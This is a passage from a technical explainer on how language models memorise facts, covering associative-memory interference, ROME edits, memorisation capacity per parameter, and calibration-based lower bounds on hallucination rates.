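Suppose the values are scores for Seattle, Paris and Rome, in that order. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0, 0), and the Eiffel Tower has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 1, 0). Their outer products add up to

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Reading with (1, 0) returns the first column, (1, 0, 0), which is exactly the value for Seattle. The two keys are at right angles, so the value stored under one doesn't affect what the other returns.

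Now add the Colosseum, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 0, 1) for Rome. There is no third direction at right angles to both existing keys, so the new one overlaps with each. Its outer product changes the bottom row of $W$ to (0.6, 0.8). The memory then gives these scores, including those for a tower that nobody stored, whose key happens to be (0.8, 0.6):

| Query | Seattle | Paris | Rome |
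|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Eiffel Tower (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Colosseum (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Unknown tower (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

All three stored landmarks still get the right city, though by smaller margins. The unknown tower gets a blend of all three stored values, and Rome scores highest, at 0.96, almost as high as a correct answer. Picking the highest score would therefore place the tower in Rome.

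The memory can also give the wrong answer for a fact it has stored. If it stores the Colosseum a second time, the bottom row doubles to (1.2, 1.6), and the Space Needle now scores 1 for Seattle and 1.2 for Rome. The Space Needle's own pair is still in the sum at full strength, but it is outweighed by the Colosseum's pair, which has a similar key and was stored twice.

ROME's edits use the same arithmetic. With each landmark stored once, one can move the Space Needle to Paris by adding the outer product of (−1, 1, 0) and its key. Its scores become 0, 1 and 0.6, as intended. But the Colosseum's key overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.6, so its scores change to 0, 1.4 and 1, and the Colosseum moves to Paris as well. To limit such damage, Meng and colleagues use the update

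$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

where $k_*$ is the key of the edited subject and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the desired output and the current one. The matrix $C$, which they estimated from Wikipedia text, records the directions that other keys commonly take. Its inverse steers the change away from those directions.

Gradient descent builds similar sums, because each training step changes a linear layer's weights by the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to show that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written as a key–value system made from its training examples. The errors shrink with repetition, as with Marta Kovalenko's birthday, so a second exposure adds less than the first.

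Real networks also have many more dimensions. In the 1,024 dimensions of the 16-layer model above, two random keys of length 1 typically overlap by only about 0.03. If the values are also random vectors of length 1, each unrelated pair changes a wrong answer's score by about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The changes have random signs, so $N$ pairs together contribute about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The right answer scores about 1, so recall should work until $N$ gets close to $d^2$. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove a result of this kind, with an extra logarithmic factor, in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. If the keys had to be at right angles, the network could store only $d$ facts, so storing more means accepting some interference. Real names are not random vectors, and similar ones can interfere more than this estimate suggests.

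The example leaves out several things that could keep a real model from hallucinating. An MLP neuron can output zero when the match is poor, which a linear memory can't do. Later layers can respond to a weak or mixed result, and post-training can make it possible for the model to answer "I don't know". So the arithmetic shows why the memory can return something even when a fact is missing, but it can't be used to predict how often a model will state something false.

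It also leaves out the wording of the question. The words "is in downtown" favour cities whatever the subject is. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified attention model goes through a stage in training, which they call "hallucination", when its answers depend only on the relation. This is much like the plateau in the biography experiments. Something similar may have happened in a finished model when GPT-2 XL misidentified the musician as a pianist. The name contributed little, and the prompt was enough to suggest an instrument.

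### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

ROME can edit a fact successfully at layers other than those where causal tracing finds it. If ROME works by overwriting a fact where the model keeps it, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact. Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J. Many of the traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, which researchers usually edit. Yet ROME edits at layer 6 achieved, on average, 99% of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability, and edits at every other layer they tried except the last achieved over 96%. Facts with stronger traces at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13 between trace strength and edit success.

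The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding each fact's trace raised this only to 94.8%. The small gain is partly a ceiling effect, because the edits nearly always worked and success therefore varied little. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and the traces still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

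They suggest that this happens because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Every layer adds to the same running vector, so a large enough change towards "Paris" can outweigh "Seattle", whichever layers "Seattle" came from. If so, ROME's success shows that layer 18 can control the answer, but not that the fact was stored there. This doesn't undermine the tracing results. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and argue only that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions.

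Recalling a fact also seems to involve more than one lookup followed by one extraction. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms, none sufficient alone, whose contributions add up to favour the correct answer.

Attempts to decode the lookup neuron by neuron have had limited success. Interpretability researchers isolated five early MLP layers of Pythia 2.8B, an open model, that together identified which of three sports an athlete played from the athlete's name, with 86% accuracy. The researchers could read the sport from the resulting vector, but they couldn't find understandable intermediate steps, and no single layer or small group of neurons was responsible for the lookup. Such steps may not exist. Nothing about the name Michael Jordan implies basketball, so a network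 can memorise the link without computing a meaningful intermediate result.

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built MLPs that hold a chosen set of facts without any training. This shows that an MLP can store facts, but not that pre-training produces the same design. Dugan and colleagues say it is still unclear how language models store facts.

### Several layers, and more than one route

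The earlier finding that enrichment happens early also holds in newer models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". They fed the other layers vectors from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the answer stayed "German", the model didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name. On average, the name needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

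However, Hochman and colleagues found no single layer responsible for a fact. Most facts needed several layers, and the model could skip at least one layer in between in 33.1% of cases in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen. For about 80% of the facts in each model, the search also found another set of layers that led to the same answer, usually with more layers and deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They suggest that an edit works when it changes a stage the name has to pass through, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. They do not know whether models normally use the alternative routes, because they saw them only when they interfered with the model.

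The role of the MLP layers is uncertain again for some models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking the early attention layers of Qwen-based models damaged factual recall more than blocking other parts did. The reason is unclear, but attention layers can store facts in principle. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store a set of facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, if the part it uses is large enough. Hochman and colleagues' experiment can't show which part Qwen relies on, because it kept or bypassed each layer's attention and MLP together.

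## How much a model can memorise before it generalises

Facts in a linear memory interfere with one another once it holds too many, and a real network can also store only a limited amount because it has a limited number of weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by training small transformers on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns that help with prediction, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising them.

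### Counting memory in bits

A program can use a language model to compress text. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. Each random string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A model that has memorised nothing about the string needs $\log_2 2{,}048 = 11$ bits per token, or 704 bits in total. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 after training, the string takes up only 64 bits, so the model has memorised the other 640.

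Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the whole training set. When there were few strings, the models memorised them all. As the number of strings grew, the total rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, as much as 36,000 strings contain. Capacity was almost proportional to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the models hardly used the extra precision for storage.

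The models trained on random strings had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but on ordinary text, to test whether an outsider could tell which passages were in the training data. Applying the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to a model of commercial size is therefore an extrapolation. The measurement seems sound, since Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated it in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* with a 2.2-million-parameter model and got 3.95 bits per parameter. They had measured only 3.04 after a sixteenth of the training, so the result depends on how long the model is trained.

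### Two bits of knowledge per parameter

In a 2024 sequel to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li had found a lower figure. They trained models on up to 20 million invented people and counted only the information about each person. Picking one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, picking one of 300 universities takes 8.2, and specifying all of a person's attributes takes 47.6. The names add a few more bits. If a model was unsure of an answer, they counted only part of that answer's bits.

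After 1,000 exposures to each person, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The depth and width of the network made little difference. Removing all the MLP layers did not lower capacity at 1,000 exposures, which is further evidence that attention layers can store facts, but it reduced capacity by more than a third at 100 exposures.

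This figure is lower than 3.6 partly because the researchers counted different things. Every token of a random string is information, and Morris and colleagues counted all of it. Allen-Zhu and Li did not count phrases in the biographies such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", although their models had to learn these too. Their models also had to store facts in a form that worked with many wordings, whereas a model trained on random strings only has to reproduce those strings.

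Another reason is repetition. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so each string in a set of 100,000 came up about 20,000 times, 20 times as often as each person in Allen-Zhu and Li's data.

With still more repetition, capacity may not grow in proportion to model size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly, using heavily tuned training settings and up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The number of facts memorised grew exponentially with the network's width, up to 49,920 facts, while earlier experiments had found roughly linear growth with the number of parameters.

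But this does not mean that each parameter can hold an unlimited amount. Basareh and colleagues gave every person or thing its own token, and the table of token vectors grew with the number of facts. They left this table out of their account of how the network's size grows, although its numbers are trained parameters too. Their result suggests that ordinary training stores much less than a transformer could hold. It is weaker evidence about facts that a web corpus mentions a hundred times.

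### An 8-billion-parameter model and its corpus

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that even a 7-billion-parameter model, with 14 billion bits, can store more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. That estimate is for a model that has been trained on every fact about 1,000 times and has learned nothing else.

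Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, the model can store 16 billion bits, or one bit for every 940 tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store one bit for every 520 tokens. A birth date like those in the biographies takes 16 bits, which is all the capacity the model has for 15,000 tokens of text at the lower rate. The model can't memorise most of its corpus, so it has to predict most of it from general patterns.

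Developers often train small models for even longer, because small models are cheaper to run. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports ratios of up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and found that longer pre-training left it with less spare capacity. When they fine-tuned it on other text, it forgot more of what it had learned.

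### When the data no longer fit

On ordinary text, a model can lower its loss by storing particular passages or by learning how language works in general. Morris and colleagues separated the two by comparing each model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. If a sentence takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 70 with the model under study, the model under study has memorised 30 bits, which the researchers call unintended memorisation. If the model under study needs 100 bits or more, none of the sentence counts as memorised, and whatever the model predicts well counts as generalisation.

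Unlike the everyday definition, this one counts the smaller model's ability to give Einstein's birthday as generalisation if the reference model can give it too, even though no rule predicts the date. The method is therefore good at detecting passages found in only one training set but can miss facts that many documents repeat.

Morris and colleagues trained models on sets of 64-token web passages. Models trained on very small sets could reproduce the second half of any training passage exactly when given the first half. As the amount of data approached a model's capacity, its predictions for new text got worse, then improved quickly once the data exceeded that capacity. This pattern is called double descent. The researchers suggest that when a model can no longer store every passage separately, it must save space by learning what the passages have in common.

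When trained on the largest datasets, the models completed training passages word for word no more often than passages they had never seen. The few successes were therefore due to generalisation, for example when the ending was easy to guess. Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates from the training data, so this result does not apply to repeated passages.

### Memorising and generalising at different speeds

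A model does not always fill its memory before it generalises. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 1 divided by 2 is 4, because 2 × 4 is 8, which is 1 more than 7. They trained the models on half of the possible problems for a prime number and tested them on the other half. A model can memorise the training answers, but it needs a general method to solve the test problems. Some models answer all the training problems correctly long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking.

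Capacity alone does not decide whether a model memorises the training answers before it generalises. For the prime 113, the 6,328 training answers take about 43,000 bits to store. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter in their setup, so a model with about 55,000 parameters should have enough room. Yet models with well over that capacity generalised without any delay.

Song and Ye explain this by comparing how long each model took to learn the general method with how long a model of the same size took to memorise an equal amount of random answers. Memorising was much slower when the answers filled more of the model's capacity. According to their fitted curve, memorising takes about 37 passes through the data when the answers fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. A small model therefore finds the general method before it can memorise the answers,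 while a larger model memorises faster and does so first.

For ten primes, they compared the model size at which the two times are equal with the size at which grokking began. The two sizes were almost perfectly correlated, although grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted. The results were inconclusive in some other settings, such as deeper networks. The theory also concerns a task with an exact rule, which arbitrary facts such as birthdays lack.

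### Facts compete with the rest of the corpus

Other text in a corpus takes up capacity that a model could use to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by making seven-eighths of the training tokens junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, models trained with junk stored slightly less than models trained without it stored after 100.

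In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and found abrupt changes in what models learned. They trained one model with 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 1.28 million people. It recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% or less of the tokens, but 80% of them when biographies made up 40%.

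This jump depended on how often a fact appeared relative to everything else in the training data, not on the total number of exposures. At a 40% share, each biography came up about 100 times. When Gu and colleagues trained the model four times as long with a 20% share, each biography came up about 200 times, but the model still learned almost nothing. A 70-million-parameter model failed to learn the biographies even after about 3,000 exposures to each, roughly one every 170 million tokens.

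They explain the jump by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. To get the lowest average loss, the model should use each bit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. Storing one bit of information about a person lowers the loss by one bit each time that fact comes up, so storing frequent facts helps more. A small model still has many common patterns to learn from web text, and learning these lowers the loss more than storing biographies would. A larger model has already learned those patterns, and the ones that remain lower the loss less. At some size, storing biographies becomes the better use of capacity. Everyone in the data appears equally often, so all the biographies reach this point at the same model size.

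Gu and colleagues derive a minimum frequency that a fact needs for a model to learn it:

$$f_{\text{min}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $M$ is the model's capacity, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models get larger. The estimated $\alpha$ is 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. When different groups of people appeared in the training data at different frequencies, the measured exponent was 1.152. By that measurement, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

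Facts in a real corpus vary in frequency, so a model's total knowledge should grow gradually even if each fact has a sharp threshold. Gu and colleagues also tested real facts, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often the facts appeared in training. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects than smaller models could, roughly as the theory predicts.

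The theory describes a perfectly trained model, which makes the best use of its capacity. Chang and colleagues also predict a minimum frequency in their explanation for the long tail, but they attribute it to models forgetting a fact between its appearances. Both explanations could be true, since a rare fact may be a poor use of capacity and also be forgotten before it next appears in training.

### Why single examples are worth memorising

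Ignoring rare facts can make a model less accurate. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, to be as accurate as possible, a learner often has to memorise examples it has seen only once. The proof is about classification, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bird. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many smaller groups, for instance different species photographed from different angles. A few of these groups are common, and very many are rare.

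Suppose a training set of 50,000 photographs contains just one of a certain kind of bird. That kind may make up about one in 50,000 of all photographs, in which case it will probably come up again and memorising the example will help. Or it may be so rare that it will never come up again, and memorising the example is useless. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so to do well on the kinds that come up again, the learner also has to memorise examples of kinds that don't.

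Feldman defines the memorisation of a label as the difference between two probabilities. For a learning algorithm $A$, a training set $S$ and its $i$-th example, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a model $h$ trained on the full set gets the example right. The second is the same probability when that example is left out of training. A label that follows from a general pattern scores near 0, because the model gets it right either way. A stranger's birthday that appears in only one example would score close to 1 if the model learned it.

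In one case, Feldman assumes 50,000 training examples from 50,000 groups, with the frequency of each group inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. The best possible learner gets about 15% of new cases wrong, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

The argument for memorisation applies even to some wrong labels. If a single example is more likely to be right than wrong, the best policy is to memorise it, even though the learner will also memorise the occasional mistake. The same should hold for a language model when a claim appears only once in its training data, because the model often has no other information to check the claim against.

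The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites later experiments in image classification and language tasks that confirm the theory, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that a model may be able to combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases.

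The main difficulty in applying Feldman's argument to language models is that it assumes a learner with room for every example, which a model with one bit for every 940 tokens does not have. Such a model would be more accurate if it memorised more of the long tail, but to make room it would have to give up something more frequent. Feldman also points out that compressing a model can reduce its accuracy most on rare groups.

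### Generalising from facts learned by rote

A fact learned by rote can also become useful later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts by placing a meaningless token between two names. For example, the model learned to produce "Cody Ross" after "Gene Finley" and this token, with nothing to indicate that Cody Ross was Gene Finley's mother. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on normally worded questions about some of the facts and tested it on others.

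The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, first memorised 100 facts for each of five relations, such as the author of a book or the capital of a country. At this stage it correctly answered 36% of normally worded questions on average. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 of the facts, always with the same question wording, and its accuracy rose to 76%. It could also answer in languages not used in the fine-tuning.

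More thorough memorisation made this step more successful. In a test with facts about authors, the researchers varied the number of passes in the rote stage and measured how well the model later answered questions in new wordings:

| Passes in the rote stage | Recall with the meaningless token | Accuracy on new wordings after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |

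After 20 passes of rote learning, the model reached 76% accuracy on new wordings with eight passes of fine-tuning on a single fact. It had apparently learned what the meaningless token stood for, which gave it access to all the other facts stored with that token.

Fine-tuning hardly helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model trained on one fixed biography per person, because it had tied each fact to the other details in the text. Wu and colleagues' facts contained only a name and a token, so their model had no other details to rely on. It had also learned from ordinary text what a question about somebody's mother means. Whether a model can later use a memorised fact seems to depend less on how often it repeated the fact than on which cues it learned to connect with the fact.

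### What the Hubble models keep word for word

Most of these experiments used small models or artificial text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *HUBBLE*, training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They planted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts in the corpus, each up to 256 times, and trained otherwise identical models without them. They chose at random how often each text appeared, so if a model predicted the frequent texts better, the repetition must have been the reason.

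One way to test whether a model remembers planted passages is to compare its loss on them with its loss on similar passages it never saw. Wei and colleagues report how well this works for little-read books and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

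| Copies in the corpus | Average tokens per copy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 0.539 |
| 4 | 125 billion | 0.556 |
| 16 | 31 billion | 0.732 |
| 64 | 8 billion | 0.996 |
| 256 | 2 billion | 1.0 |

A single copy of a passage left almost no measurable trace, while 64 copies made it easy to recognise. Reciting a passage took more copies than recognising it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies measurably lowered the loss on Wikipedia passages, but it took 16 to measurably increase how often the model produced exact continuations.

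In nearly every test, the models memorised the same texts less well in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, even though the texts appeared the same number of times in both. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that a fact's frequency relative to the rest of the data matters more than its total number of exposures. Larger models, however, memorised more at any given number of copies.

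The biographies show that a model's recall can depend heavily on the prompt. After training on 100 billion tokens that included only 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could fill in missing personal details almost perfectly if the prompt included the rest of the biography. With only the person's name, it did much worse. Performance on planted test questions depended just as much on their wording. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the models did worse on questions they had seen in training in a different format than on questions they had never seen.

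A model can still reproduce rare passages word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined long passages that the open model Comma copied from its training data without any prompt. Judging by their first 50 tokens, 40% of these passages appeared at least 100 times in the data, but 18% appeared only once. These figures cover only passages that the model copied, so they do not measure how likely it is to copy a given rare passage.

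Wei and colleagues also varied when the texts appeared, using 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the model forgot them over the remaining 75 billion tokens. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the same copies were spread over all of training.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite, since it reports that Pythia-1B did much of its memorising early in training. But Wei and colleagues stopped showing their models the early texts. In an ordinary corpus, a passage that a model memorises early may recur, and each new copy can reinforce it before the model forgets it.

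## Why birthdays seen once predict invented facts

The Hubble models retained almost nothing of a passage that appeared only once in their training data. The number of facts that appear only once also gives an estimate of how much the corpus leaves out. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) used this estimate to prove that a well-calibrated model must produce a certain share of false statements, even if it has unlimited memory and every sentence in its corpus is true. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof in 2025 to cover questions and "I don't know" answers, and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026.

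Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often write that. But a model that writes the whole sentence by predicting likely words will almost always describe a lunch that never happened. No rule separates real lunches from invented ones. Arithmetic does have rules, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get an inequality such as 17 < 252,395 wrong, even if nobody has ever written it down.

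### From generating statements to classifying them

The 2025 proof starts by using the model as a classifier. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which by assumption is always valid, and the other half are random picks from all the plausible errors. The classifier looks up the probability that the model gives to each statement. If this is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, it labels the statement valid, and otherwise it labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

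$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

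The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. If it accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a probability above $1/|E|$. But the statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, because the $|E|$ errors together make up half the test. So the model generates the false statement at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

Now suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model also has about 30% of its output below the threshold. True statements can make up only a small part of that 30%, because each one there has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and together they reach at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest must be false, so the share of the model's output that is false is again about twice the classifier's error.

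A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose there are no abstentions and a model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%.

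Classifiers can also fail because the model is poor. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it, so it cannot use "She" to choose "her mind" over "his mind" at the end of "She lost it and was completely out of". If "she" and "he" are equally common, it must get at least half of these sentences wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A better model can avoid errors like these, but it still cannot work out a birthday that its corpus never mentions.

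### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

To quantify this, Kalai and colleagues need to know how often new text from the same source would state a fact missing from the corpus. They use the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing came up with and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three other people once each. Three of the ten mentions are singletons, meaning that they give a fact that appears only once. The singleton rate is a share of mentions rather than people, so it is 30% here even though three of the five people appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate uses this rate as the probability that the next mention will be of somebody new.

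A fact that makes up a share $p$ of all mentions appears exactly once among $N$ mentions with probability $Np(1-p)^{N-1}$, so on average it adds $p(1-p)^{N-1}$ to the singleton rate. It is missing with probability $(1-p)^N$, so on average it adds $p(1-p)^N$ to the share that the corpus has missed. These two amounts differ by a factor of $1-p$, which is close to 1 for a rare fact. Summed over all facts, the average singleton rate and the average missed share differ by at most $1/N$.

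The theorem concerns arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, which chance picks from the possible ones, independently of all other questions. The text either gives this answer or says "I don't know", and the singleton rate leaves out the abstentions. Nothing in the training data depends on the answer to a question that the corpus never answers, so the proof can treat these answers as if chance picked them after training had ended. Whatever the classifier has already decided about each date, it will then be wrong half the time on average. Multiplying by two gives back the whole missing share, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

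$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 in the second term is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample.

Suppose that 20% of birthday mentions are singletons, that each person has 364 wrong dates, and that the corpus contains 100 million mentions:

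| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.5% |
| Subtract (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 1.5% |
| Lower bound, before subtracting δ | 18.0% |

So a perfectly calibrated model gives a false date in at least 18% of its responses, if questions about each person come up as often as in the corpus. With only a million mentions, the third term would be 11.8%, and the bound would fall to 7.7%. Most country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore predicts no errors about them, and models do rarely get them wrong.

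### A fact seen once can still be memorised

The theorem allows a model to memorise a fact it has seen only once. In the second half of the theorem, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in the corpus, however rare. If the corpus does not answer a question, the algorithm abstains at the same rate as real text and otherwise picks an answer at random, so all its errors concern people whose birthdays the corpus left out. In the example above, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so the lower bound of 18% could not be much higher.

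A model may reproduce Marta Kovalenko's birthday perfectly even if it appears in only one obituary. Her obituary matters to the theorem only because many people with a single obituary suggest that many others have none in the corpus. Duplicating every obituary would reduce the measured singleton rate to zero but give the model no information about the people who are missing. It would also break the theorem's assumption that each training example is drawn independently.

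Real models also make errors about facts in their training data, because their memory is limited. The theorem's lower bound does not depend on these errors.

### Why training favours calibration

A model could avoid all false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything. This is consistent with the theorem, because such a model would be badly calibrated. If real text always gave a date, the model's $\delta$ would be 1 and the bound would be negative. The argument therefore depends on pre-training making $\delta$ small.

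Kalai and colleagues give a short reason why it should. Suppose 70% of a model's output lies above the threshold, but only 60% of real text does. Multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by a number $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. When $s = 1$, nothing has changed yet, and the slope of the average cross-entropy loss is

$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A) = 0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$$

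where $\hat{p}(A)$ and $p(A)$ are the shares of the model's output and of real text above the threshold. The slope is positive, so making $s$ slightly smaller lowers the loss. A model that can make this adjustment has not reached a minimum until the two shares are equal, which means that $\delta$ is 0.

This is a weak kind of calibration because it concerns only one threshold. Even a model that gives every possible text the same probability satisfies it. But the calibration has to hold for whole statements, not just single tokens. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models are calibrated token by token but rarely hallucinate, because most of their output is gibberish.

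Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the corpus would not solve the problem either, because a calibrated model gives that answer only as often as it appears in the corpus, whether or not the model has seen the right date.

### Testing the link with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated each fact a random number of times, using distributions that make a few facts very common and most rare. Each model trained on 10,000 statements sampled from this pool and then generated 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose in a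 roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

The theorem allows error rates below the singleton rate if a model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. Some of the errors may instead have occurred because a bigram model chooses the year based only on the genre, so it can combine parts of two true facts into a false one.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four transformers on invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. They also tested the calibration term by making a model overconfident while holding the singleton rate at 27.65%. Late in the training of T5-Small, a model with separate parts for reading and writing text, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy when prompted for particular facts stayed about the same.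 With ordinary training, accuracy kept improving slowly, but the hallucination rate stayed higher.

They suggest that the repetition makes the model more likely to generate facts it has already learned well. This helps when the prompt leaves the choice of facts open, but it can't supply a birthday the model hasn't learned. In two GPT-2 models, whose basic design is closer to that of current language models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a current assistant.

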